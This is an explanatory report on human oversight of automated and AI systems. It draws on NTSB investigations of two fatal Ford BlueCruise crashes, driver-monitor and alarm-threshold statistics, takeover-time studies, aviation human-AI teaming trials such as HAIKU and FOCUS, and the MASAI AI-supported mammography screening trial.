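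Such short looks are a poor way to detect unexpected hazards. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people could spot a sudden hazard in under half a second of video when half the scenes contained one. When only 1% of scenes contained one, people who saw the scenes briefly missed the hazard 57% of the time.

According to the NTSB, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That window is slightly too short, because the glance that set off the first warning began at least five seconds before the warning. The total fits the last 34 to 37 seconds, and the recorded glances within the last 30 seconds add up to at least 10 seconds.

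Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter standard for top marks. It expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, and also after a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count, so none of the driver's last three looks at the road would have reset it. The data do not show whether he watched the road for two full seconds between the warnings, so it is unclear whether a car built to this standard would have warned him sooner about his accumulated glances away.

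Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 miles per hour in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both of them died. The Mach-E had alerted its driver to look up 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the driver monitor recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road.

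A photograph from the monitor's camera, taken two seconds before impact, contradicts that reading. It shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another driver in the same model of car with a phone in that position. Whenever he looked at the phone, the monitor recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver, so it does not capture what lies between the wheel and the windscreen.

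She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash; Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Cannabis may have added to the effect. Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature uses a driver's steering to detect drowsiness, so it could not work while BlueCruise was steering.

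### Speed and automatic braking

On the road in Philadelphia, a driver could see the stopped cars from about 160 metres away. A driver covers that distance in five seconds at 71 miles per hour and in 7.9 seconds at the speed limit of 45, but needs part of it for braking. With hard braking at 1 g, the rate the NTSB uses in its calculations, a driver at 71 miles per hour would have had about 3.4 seconds to notice the cars and start to brake, compared with 6.9 seconds at the speed limit. The real margin may have been smaller, because a car ahead swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them until it swerved.

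Ford's car had an optional feature that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit. BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers who used it could set it to allow 20 miles per hour over the limit. The NTSB inferred from the car's speed that the feature was off.

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not brake either one. In Philadelphia, the combined camera and radar system detected the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact but assigned it a confidence of 0, and braking requires 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

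Ford told investigators that these limits are common to the industry. Its representatives said they would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle reliably enough to brake for it at night and at high speed. Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the 65-mile-per-hour limit.

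Ford knew that above that speed, the driver was the main protection against hitting a stopped car. But the monitor applied the same five-second rule everywhere, including on an empty motorway at night and in a work zone. The car already measured its speed, so it could have required more of the driver in the conditions where it was least capable.

Even late braking would have helped a great deal. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began to brake 45 metres away. Crash data suggest that the lower impact speed would reduce the chance of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

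### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard, which may be why he had stopped there. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, with the distraction again linked to overreliance. Her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed.

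The NTSB recommended that the driver-monitoring systems in Ford's new cars add up short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time warnings to limit how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to require automatic braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to limit speeding, though it cannot force Ford to make these changes.

The NTSB credits Ford's system with limiting hands-free driving to mapped roads and monitoring the driver through a camera as well as grip sensors. Some earlier systems relied on the steering wheel alone to do this. Tesla's Autopilot detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes it was on before a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida.

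Two fatal crashes can show how a driver monitor fails, but not how often, because investigators do not examine the trips on which a chime made the driver look up in time.

### Tesla drivers filmed asleep

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transport secretary what regulators were doing about Tesla drivers who sleep at the wheel. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026. Shepardson says the videos appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, while Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes the drivers as "asleep or otherwise distracted". NBC also found 13 citations police had issued to drivers in California.

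The videos cannot show how common sleeping is. Nobody knows how many hours of driving they represent, how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, or how many clips people staged. The 17 videos from 2026 might reflect more sleeping, more Teslas with the software, or more interest in posting such clips. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a random sample of trips with the automation on and a reliable way of recognising sleep.

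If even a few of the clips are genuine, though, they show that a driver can sleep for some time without the car stopping. Tesla's driver monitor tracks eyes, head movement and steering input. Popa reports that owners have defeated it with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." If other owners feel the same, improvements in the AI's driving would lead to more of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

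Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. A driver who follows that advice hands more of the task to the automation when they are least able to supervise it.

### How long a takeover takes

A warning has to come early enough for the operator to regain control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, when the situation was less urgent, when they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the takeover request was only visual or absent.

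People take even longer when they can choose when to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. Designing for the average would therefore leave many drivers too little time. In Philadelphia, the driver had at most 3.4 seconds, which would have been just enough for an average takeover but not for a slightly slower one.

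Glances away from the road also impair drivers' responses after they look back. In a simulator experiment by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, which the NTSB cites, people driving manually met a hazard just after they looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and collisions were more frequent.

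Most takeover experiments begin with the car alerting the driver to take over. In the BlueCruise crashes, the car gave no alert because it did not detect the obstacle, so the drivers had to notice for themselves that they needed to take over. Research cited by the NTSB also describes drivers who saw a hazard but expected the automation to deal with it. A camera pointed at the driver's eyes would miss this failure because the driver is awake and looking at the hazard. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare what the driver could see with how the driver was responding.

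SafeSCAD, one of the University of York programme's automated driving projects, tried to predict driver takeovers before they were needed. Its researchers trained a neural network called DeepTake on vehicle data, drivers' physiological signals and their questionnaire answers. In *DeepTake*, Erfan Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) report 96% accuracy in predicting whether a driver would take over, 93% for how quickly, and 83% for how well.

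A car could use such predictions to warn a slow driver earlier. But the accuracy figures give all mistakes equal weight, although predicting that a slow driver will be quick is far more dangerous than the reverse. The results also come from a simulator, where drivers expect to be interrupted.

In another part of SafeSCAD, Radu Calinescu and colleagues designed a controller that chooses between alerts and changes in speed according to how attentive the driver seems (*Maintaining Driver Attentiveness in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving*, 2021). They verified it mathematically against a model of the driver and car, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model, including its assumptions about how often the neural network misjudges the driver. Slowing down is still sensible when the driver's attentiveness is in doubt, because it gives the driver more time even if the alert fails.

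### False alarms and the choice of threshold

A monitor can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a driver is inattentive in 1% of ten-second intervals, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also sounds in 2% of the attentive ones. In 10,000 intervals, it catches 95 of the 100 inattentive ones and raises 198 false alarms in the other 9,900, so only 32% of its 293 alarms are correct.

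Ten thousand intervals are about 28 hours of driving, so the driver would hear seven false alarms an hour and three or four true ones. Real systems can warn drivers more often. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which a hands-on system gave its first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 miles per hour.

Alarm fatigue, in which operators stop using a monitor after many false alarms, can cancel the benefit of making the monitor sensitive. The designer can move the alarm threshold, but in the signal detection model from the previous section, this only trades false alarms for missed failures, or the reverse.

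| Threshold | Inattentive intervals caught (of 100) | False alarms (in 9,900) | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 842 | 11% |
| Middle | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| High | 80 | 21 | 79% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high removes 177 false alarms but misses 15 more inattentive intervals. If drivers responded to every alarm, the middle threshold would be better whenever a miss did more than about 12 times the harm of a false alarm, as missing a distracted driver at motorway speed probably does. But if false alarms led drivers to ignore half of all alarms, alarms at the middle threshold would correct only about 48 of the 100 inattentive intervals. Alarms at the high threshold would correct 80 if drivers still trusted them enough to respond every time.

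A designer can soften the trade-off by using different thresholds for different actions. The system can turn on a quiet light when the evidence is weak and brake only when it is strong. The threshold can also vary with the conditions. If drivers are inattentive in 10% of intervals late at night, 84% of the alarms from the middle threshold would be true, so a more sensitive setting would annoy them less than it would by day. The extra sensitivity would also be more useful at night, when stopped cars are harder for both drivers and sensors to see.

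Better signals improve detection more than any choice of threshold. For example, a camera that could recognise a phone at the top of the steering wheel would catch more distraction without raising more false alarms.

### When the override rate falls

Some interaction failures develop too slowly to trigger an alarm. An operator who checks the AI a little less each month may never do anything that looks wrong on any given day. Organisations can look for such changes in override rates, near-miss reports and audits of the outputs that operators accepted.

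The override rate is the easiest measure to collect but is also the most easily misread. Suppose controllers at first override about 10% of the landing-sequence assistant's recommendations, but only 5% a year later. The AI may have improved, or the controllers may have stopped checking its recommendations closely.

| | At first | A year later, if the AI improved | A year later, if controllers grew less watchful |
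|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong ones that controllers override | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Right ones that controllers override | 2% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, as a share of all | 2.0% | 0.8% | 6.5% |

The two explanations give almost the same override rate, but under the second, controllers accept eight times as many errors. Response times don't distinguish the explanations either, because controllers who know the system well and controllers who have stopped reading its output both answer faster. Managers can make the problem worse by setting productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues warn can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them. Under such targets, a falling override rate looks like success.

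An audit of accepted recommendations can show whether the AI has improved or the controllers have grown less watchful. If experts re-examined 200 randomly chosen recommendations that controllers had accepted, they would expect to find about two errors in the first case and 14 in the second. The experts need time and later information, such as the aircraft's actual fuel on landing, and they should not know what the controller decided. They will still miss errors that are as hard for them to recognise as they were for the controller.

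Seeded test cases measure watchfulness directly. The organisation inserts prepared wrong recommendations and counts how many the operator catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. With 20 seeded errors, the controllers in the example would catch about 16 if they were as watchful as before and about seven if they were not. Treating 12 or more catches as a sign that they were as watchful as before, and fewer as a sign that they were not, would be right at least about 98% of the time in either case. Reliably detecting a smaller drop in the catch rate, from 80% to 70%, would take almost 300 seeded errors in each period.

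Seeded test cases have to be harmless. A hospital can add an old scan to a radiologist's list and reveal the test as soon as the radiologist has decided. An air traffic unit should not show a false recommendation to a controller who is handling real aircraft, so it would have to use a simulator, where controllers may be more careful than usual. Frequent seeding may also keep operators more alert, as added errors can in an experiment. This is a benefit, but it means the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues.

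Near-miss reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Someone has to notice the event and be willing to report it, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often near misses happen. In both BlueCruise crashes, another driver had narrowly avoided the stopped car moments earlier. The near miss in San Antonio would probably have gone unrecorded if a crash had not followed.

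### Layers of oversight

Operators cannot see most of these trends from their own seats. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, which can pass problems to each other:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the AI, the task or the organisation. A developer might notice that accuracy is drifting and retrain the model.
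- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to insist on retraining.

A radiologist who overrides a wrong output protects one patient. If the radiologist also reports it, a clinical safety officer can look for a pattern, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to the patients for whom it works. Gaube and colleagues propose this layered framework but do not test whether organisations with all the layers catch more failures. When they applied it to hiring, they identified a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

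The BlueCruise crashes exposed weaknesses in every layer. In real time, the drivers failed to notice the obstacles, and the monitor did not detect that the drivers were inattentive. At the systemic layer, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post the driver had written on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Ford's programmes for collecting data from its cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

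NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes that involve driver-assistance systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars sent. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes and that such a large difference suggests a cause other than how the systems perform. A regulator who ranked manufacturers by these counts could penalise the one that was best at finding its own crashes.

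Cars also kept too little data to reconstruct a slow failure. In the San Antonio crash, the driver's inattention built up over more than half a minute, but the detailed gaze record covered only five seconds. The module that should have stored what the car's sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash.

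## What can simulations and trials show about the combined system?

Before a human-AI team enters service, there are no crashes or near misses to investigate, so the evidence has to come from studies. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE, a standards body, to look at how manufacturers allow for human behaviour in safety assessments. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports that aircraft makers use their own processes to check their assumptions about crews. The industry has no established document on how to do this or how much evidence is enough.

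Researchers can choose from six main designs, which differ in who takes part and where the AI's errors come from.

| Design | Who takes part | Where the errors come from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert walkthrough | Designers, developers, human factors specialists and a few operators | The team imagines them | Which hazards need a test |
| Prototype with a hidden human playing the AI | A handful of operators | The hidden person follows a script | Whether operators understand and want a function that nobody has built yet |
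| Simulation with real operators | A few to a few dozen pilots or controllers | Researchers trigger faults, or the AI makes its own | How operators respond to faults that would be too dangerous to create in service |
| Many readers judging the same cases | Tens of clinicians | Researchers choose or plant cases the AI gets wrong | How often clinicians miss the AI's errors or spoil its right answers |
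| Randomised trial in service | Clinicians at work and up to tens of thousands of patients | They arise naturally | Whether introducing the AI changes the results of the whole process |
| Field data | Everyone who uses the system | They arise naturally | Rare events and slow changes, but seldom their cause |

A small simulator study can still be necessary alongside a large trial, because it can produce rare emergencies on demand. A year-long trial of the landing-sequence assistant, for example, might not include a single fuel emergency.

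### Choosing what to measure

The most direct measure is the outcome, such as the fuel left on landing or the share of cancers found. Serious outcomes are rare, so researchers also measure things that should affect them. To measure situation awareness, they can freeze a simulator, blank the screens and ask the controller where each aircraft is and what it will do next. They usually measure workload with a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure and effort.

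CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes simulator flights with a cockpit assistant called AIR-DA, in which researchers recorded the pilots' strategic decisions, workload and situation awareness, then asked about trust. These measures need to be interpreted together, because workload can fall for a good reason, such as the AI taking over routine tasks, or a bad one, such as the pilot no longer checking the AI.

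Time to detect a fault runs from the moment the researchers trigger it to the first sign that the operator has noticed. Suppose ten controllers each have one minute to notice that a landing sequence has stopped updating without warning. Seven notice, after 12 seconds on average, and three do not. The useful result is that 70% noticed in time, because the 12-second average leaves out the three controllers who matter most.

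*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that good controlling is hard to translate into numbers, so generating large sets of test scenarios, as developers of automated vehicles do, is not enough. The paper adapts the basic course for trainee controllers into a framework for assessing AI agents. This framework tests whether the agent is competent, but not whether a controller can catch its mistakes.

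### HAIKU's use cases and requirements

HAIKU was a European research project on AI assistants in aviation. It began in September 2022 with 15 partners and has now finished, at a total cost of about €8.2 million according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming knowledge and understanding aviation safety*. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists six use cases:

- helping a pilot recover from a sudden, startling event
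- helping a crew plan a new route
- helping a coordinator manage drone and air-taxi traffic
- helping tower controllers with routine tasks for approaching aircraft
- analysing an airport's safety data
- monitoring the risk of infection inside an airport.

By February 2024 the project had run a first round of validation for all six.

HAIKU's researchers also wrote human factors requirements for designers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) gives the final set of 165, which covers eight areas, from human-centred design to whether the organisation is ready for the system. The project applied them to two cockpit prototypes and one control tower prototype.

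*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert walkthrough that applied an earlier version of the question set, with 160 questions, to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a real prototype that resembles the imagined landing-sequence system. The prototype numbers the aircraft waiting to use a single runway, updates the order when something changes, and explains the change if the controller asks. For each question, a designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and an operational user decided together whether the design met the requirement, needed a change, was too immature to judge, or fell outside the requirement's scope.

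One question was whether the system makes clear when it has resolved a situation that set off an alert. The team answered yes, because arrows appear when the sequence changes, but added that the arrows might need to be more obvious since some participants had missed them in the first validation. The number of "yes" answers is therefore weak evidence of safety. The note about the missed arrows is more useful, and it came from watching people use the prototype.

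The team also worked through failures step by step. In one, the connection between the AI and the controller's screen breaks, so the screen keeps showing an old sequence. In another, unannounced flying-school aircraft appear on the radar and the assistant leaves them out of the sequence. In a third, a new controller takes over the position while the sequence is changing, which led the team to recommend adding the assistant to the handover checklist.

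Each analysis took between one and five days plus preparation, which is little time for a method that can find a hazard before the software is finished. But the walkthrough could not show how long a controller would take to notice the outdated sequence. To find out, researchers would have to break the connection in a simulator without warning the controller.

### Pilots and the FOCUS assistant

For the startle use case, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues tested an assistant for a pilot flying alone (*FOCUS*). Cockpit lights brighten and dim to guide the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates like a calm heartbeat. An eye tracker records which instruments the pilot has looked at, and the assistant draws coloured boxes around important readings the pilot has neglected.

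FOCUS is meant to switch itself on when it detects that the pilot is startled. The researchers had not yet built the detector, so an experimenter switched FOCUS on instead, a method called Wizard of Oz. This let them test the help FOCUS gives, but not how often a real detector would miss a startled pilot or interrupt a calm one.

Five professional pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone. Four were qualified to fly the A320 and one a Boeing aircraft. Each experienced a lightning strike on final approach, with a bang, a flash and the loss of automation. For three of them, cargo also shifted shortly after take-off, which pitched the nose up. The researchers recorded the pilots' heart activity, sweating, muscle activity and facial expressions, and interviewed them afterwards.

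The lightning startled the pilots as intended. On average, they rated their startle at 7.0 out of 10 and their surprise at 7.6. They welcomed the boxes, rating the support for situation awareness 3.85 out of 5, and one pilot said the boxes had shown him a change in speed that he had missed. The breathing lights were less successful, because the pilots were too busy with the emergency to follow them. Nobody noticed the vibration during the flights. The pilots were also unsure whether FOCUS achieved its purpose of reducing the harmful effects of startle.

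The simulator exposed an unplanned fault. The eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot had looked at the heading or the aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline, so the red boxes meant to restore attention stayed on instruments the pilot had already checked. Some pilots found the growing number of boxes overwhelming and did not know where to look first.

These results are good reasons to redesign FOCUS, but they do not show that it makes flying safer. Duchevet and colleagues say the sample was too small for statistical analysis, and they did not compare flights with and without the assistant.

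Small samples are common in this field because licensed operators are scarce and simulators are expensive. CODA, another European project, tested an assistant that takes over some of a controller's tasks or flights based on the controller's predicted mental state. Four controllers took part in the final simulation in March 2025 (Bonelli, 2026, *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation*). They worked at realistic workstations and spoke by radio to people playing pilots.

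The CODA project's website reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. Even if all four controllers improved on a given measure, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each was equally likely to improve or get worse.

Simulation is more informative when the AI makes its own mistakes. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues put 23 pilots through recreated fatal accidents with an assistant that could alert them. Using alerts sparingly greatly improved safety, but a naive version of the assistant made fatal accidents more frequent because the language model behind it invented information. A Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human follows a script in place of the AI, would probably not have produced those errors, so it could have supported the idea without revealing the danger.

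### The statistics of rare failure

Suppose operators face n independent faults and handle every one correctly. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If operators complete n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is about 3/n for large n. Three hundred failure-free trials therefore support a claim that operators fail less than 1% of the time, but no stronger claim. Supporting a claimed failure rate below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 failure-free trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so researchers would need about 475 trials to support the 1% claim.

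With very few trials, the equation has to be solved exactly. If five pilots each handled one emergency correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

Trials by the same operator are not independent. A controller who overlooks one outdated sequence is more likely than a colleague to overlook the next. The within-operator correlation, ρ, is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always gets the same result. If each operator does m trials, the effective number of trials is approximately:

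Effective number = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 30 operators doing ten trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 107 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. The table shows how the bound depends on the number of operators, assuming the same correlation and no failures.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective number | 95% upper bound |
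|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 | 2.1% |

Giving the 30 operators ten times as many trials barely helps, because the effective number stays below 150 and the bound above 2% however many trials they complete. Researchers can get past that limit only by recruiting more operators. They also have to take the correlation from another source, such as an earlier study, because a run without failures contains no information about how failures cluster.

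Researchers need far fewer trials if they plant AI errors than if they wait for errors to occur. Suppose the AI is known to err once in 1,000 recommendations, and a simulation with planted errors shows that controllers miss at most 2.8% of them. Together, the AI and controllers would then let through at most 2.8 errors per 100,000 recommendations. To show the same by observing ordinary work, researchers would need about 107,000 independent recommendations without a missed error. The estimate from the simulation is valid only if the planted errors resemble real ones and controllers are as watchful at work as in the simulator.

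### Many readers, the same cases

Medical researchers can plant errors more easily than aviation researchers because they can show a stored scan to any number of clinicians. The usual design compares each clinician's readings of the same cases with and without the AI, made some weeks apart so that memory does not help.

Experiments are an efficient way to measure what happens when the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment on automation bias, 27 radiologists each saw 12 wrong ratings, which gave 324 decisions about bad advice. The decisions are not independent, since they share readers and cases, but collecting as many in ordinary practice would take far longer. Such experiments are less realistic than ordinary practice because nobody's treatment depends on the answer, and errors or cancers are much more common than at work.

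*Augmentation or erosion?* grades the evidence that AI helps clinicians detect disease as stronger than the evidence that it misleads them, because only the evidence of benefit comes from large randomised trials. The review describes the study designs correctly, but the difference between them is partly unavoidable. An ethics committee could allow a trial of an AI expected to help patients, but not one that deliberately gave their doctors wrong advice, so evidence about the harm from bad advice will continue to come mainly from experiments on stored or invented cases.

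### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after reading the images without them. They were instructed to recall for further tests any woman in the top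 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's to read. The same people therefore worked in both groups, so it is unlikely that one group had better readers. But they knew which group they were reading, and experience with the AI may have changed how they read without it.

The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, at which they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, and the trial continued. The full results are in two later papers, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

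| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the best available sign of what screening missed. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more of them than screening without AI. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met that criterion.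 The result does not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

This is very strong evidence about a whole screening process, because the radiologists were doing their normal work, cancers were as rare as usual, and only 0.2% of the women declined to take part. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group, which radiologists then read in the standard way. The researchers still counted those women in the AI group, so the results include the software's failures.

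AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the remaining 65 or so would have stayed undiagnosed during the follow-up without AI. Some would have appeared at a later screening, so the AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis.

Hernström and colleagues report the somewhat reassuring finding that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis could also explain some of the rise in sensitivity, because sensitivity counts only cancers that were eventually diagnosed.

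### What MASAI leaves unknown about reliance

MASAI tested several changes together: one reader instead of two for most women, a visible risk score, marks on the images and an instruction about the highest-risk cases. The trial shows that the combination worked, but not which changes were responsible.

The trial also does not show how far individual radiologists relied on the AI. They saw the risk score before reading each examination, so there is no record of what they would have decided without it. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists. They expected them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

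Because the false-positive rate did not rise, Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias. That is evidence against radiologists recalling healthy women because the AI flagged them, but it provides little evidence about whether they look less carefully when the score is low.

The safety analysis illustrates how hard that error would be to detect. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Either those women had very few visible cancers, or the radiologists overlooked some. In earlier studies, the same AI version placed 45% of interval cancers in the highest score group, so most had lower scores. In MASAI, a single radiologist would have read those examinations after being told that the risk was low or intermediate. The final interval cancer rate suggests that any extra misses among them were too few to outweigh the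 gains elsewhere.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to recall all the women in its top 1% of risk except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9%. In the safety analysis, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this group had cancer. Judging whether they were right to dismiss the others would require knowing how many of those women later developed cancer.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the AI more. The cancer detection rate was 20% higher with AI in the safety analysis and 29% higher in the whole trial. If the researchers did not revise the earlier counts, subtracting them from the final ones leaves 94 cancers among 13,047 women with AI and 59 among 12,848 without, a rate 57% higher with AI in the last part of the trial. With so few cancers, chance could easily explain the increase from 20% to 57% (p is about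 0.17). If trust did grow, radiologists could detect more of the cancers that the AI flags but miss more of those it doesn't.

A different trial design would separate the AI's own detections from its influence on radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. Researchers can then identify which cancers each radiologist and the AI found. But such a trial cannot show what happens when radiologists see the score as they read, as they did in MASAI.

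### What field data add

Field data cover more people and more unusual events than any trial, but the groups they compare may differ in more than their use of AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%. The MASAI trial also found an increase, of 29%, but the sizes are hard to compare because a clinic that adopts AI may also have newer equipment, different patients or more enthusiastic radiologists.

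Accident and incident records can show how operators handle problems that no one planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases, no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Pilots therefore handled an equipment failure without written instructions in about a quarter of the incidents.

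A simulation built around known failures would not capture this contribution, and might lead a designer to conclude that the pilot adds little. But the records do not give a success rate, because the analysis included only events in which pilots succeeded.

### Threats to validity

Participants in a simulation usually expect something to go wrong. The FOCUS pilots did not know that lightning would strike, but they knew that the assistant was meant for startling events. The laboratory work on rare hazards that the NTSB cited suggests that frequent faults also keep operators alert.

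The remedy is to give each operator a single fault late in a long, uneventful session, or at least to report the response to the first fault separately. But with one fault per person, it is hard to run enough trials. A bound of 1% requires 300 operators, so researchers may have to accept a weaker claim in order to measure realistic vigilance rather than the vigilance of people who expect a fault.

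Volunteers may also be more skilled than the people who will use the system. Stanford (2026) describes an AI assistant that finds information for pilots during emergencies, which researchers tested in a simulator and then on a Learjet with pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Test pilots are a sensible choice for a first flight, but they are specifically trained to handle unfamiliar aircraft and faults.

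The MASAI radiologists were also experienced. All but two had more than five years' practice, and only those with more than two years could read alone with the AI. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to less experienced readers. A developer can reduce this problem by drawing participants at random from the staff roster, recording who refuses, and recruiting enough newer staff for their results to be reported separately.

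Short studies end before operators form habits. An operator who first uses an AI in the morning will probably still be checking its output that afternoon. The MASAI trial ran for 20 months, long enough for routines to develop, but it covered only one screening round, and Lång and colleagues warn that proof of the AI's safety could lead to over-reliance later. Researchers should therefore retest the same operators after, say, three, six and twelve months of normal use, with new cases of equal difficulty. They should also test the operators separately without the AI to measure any long-term loss of unaided skill.

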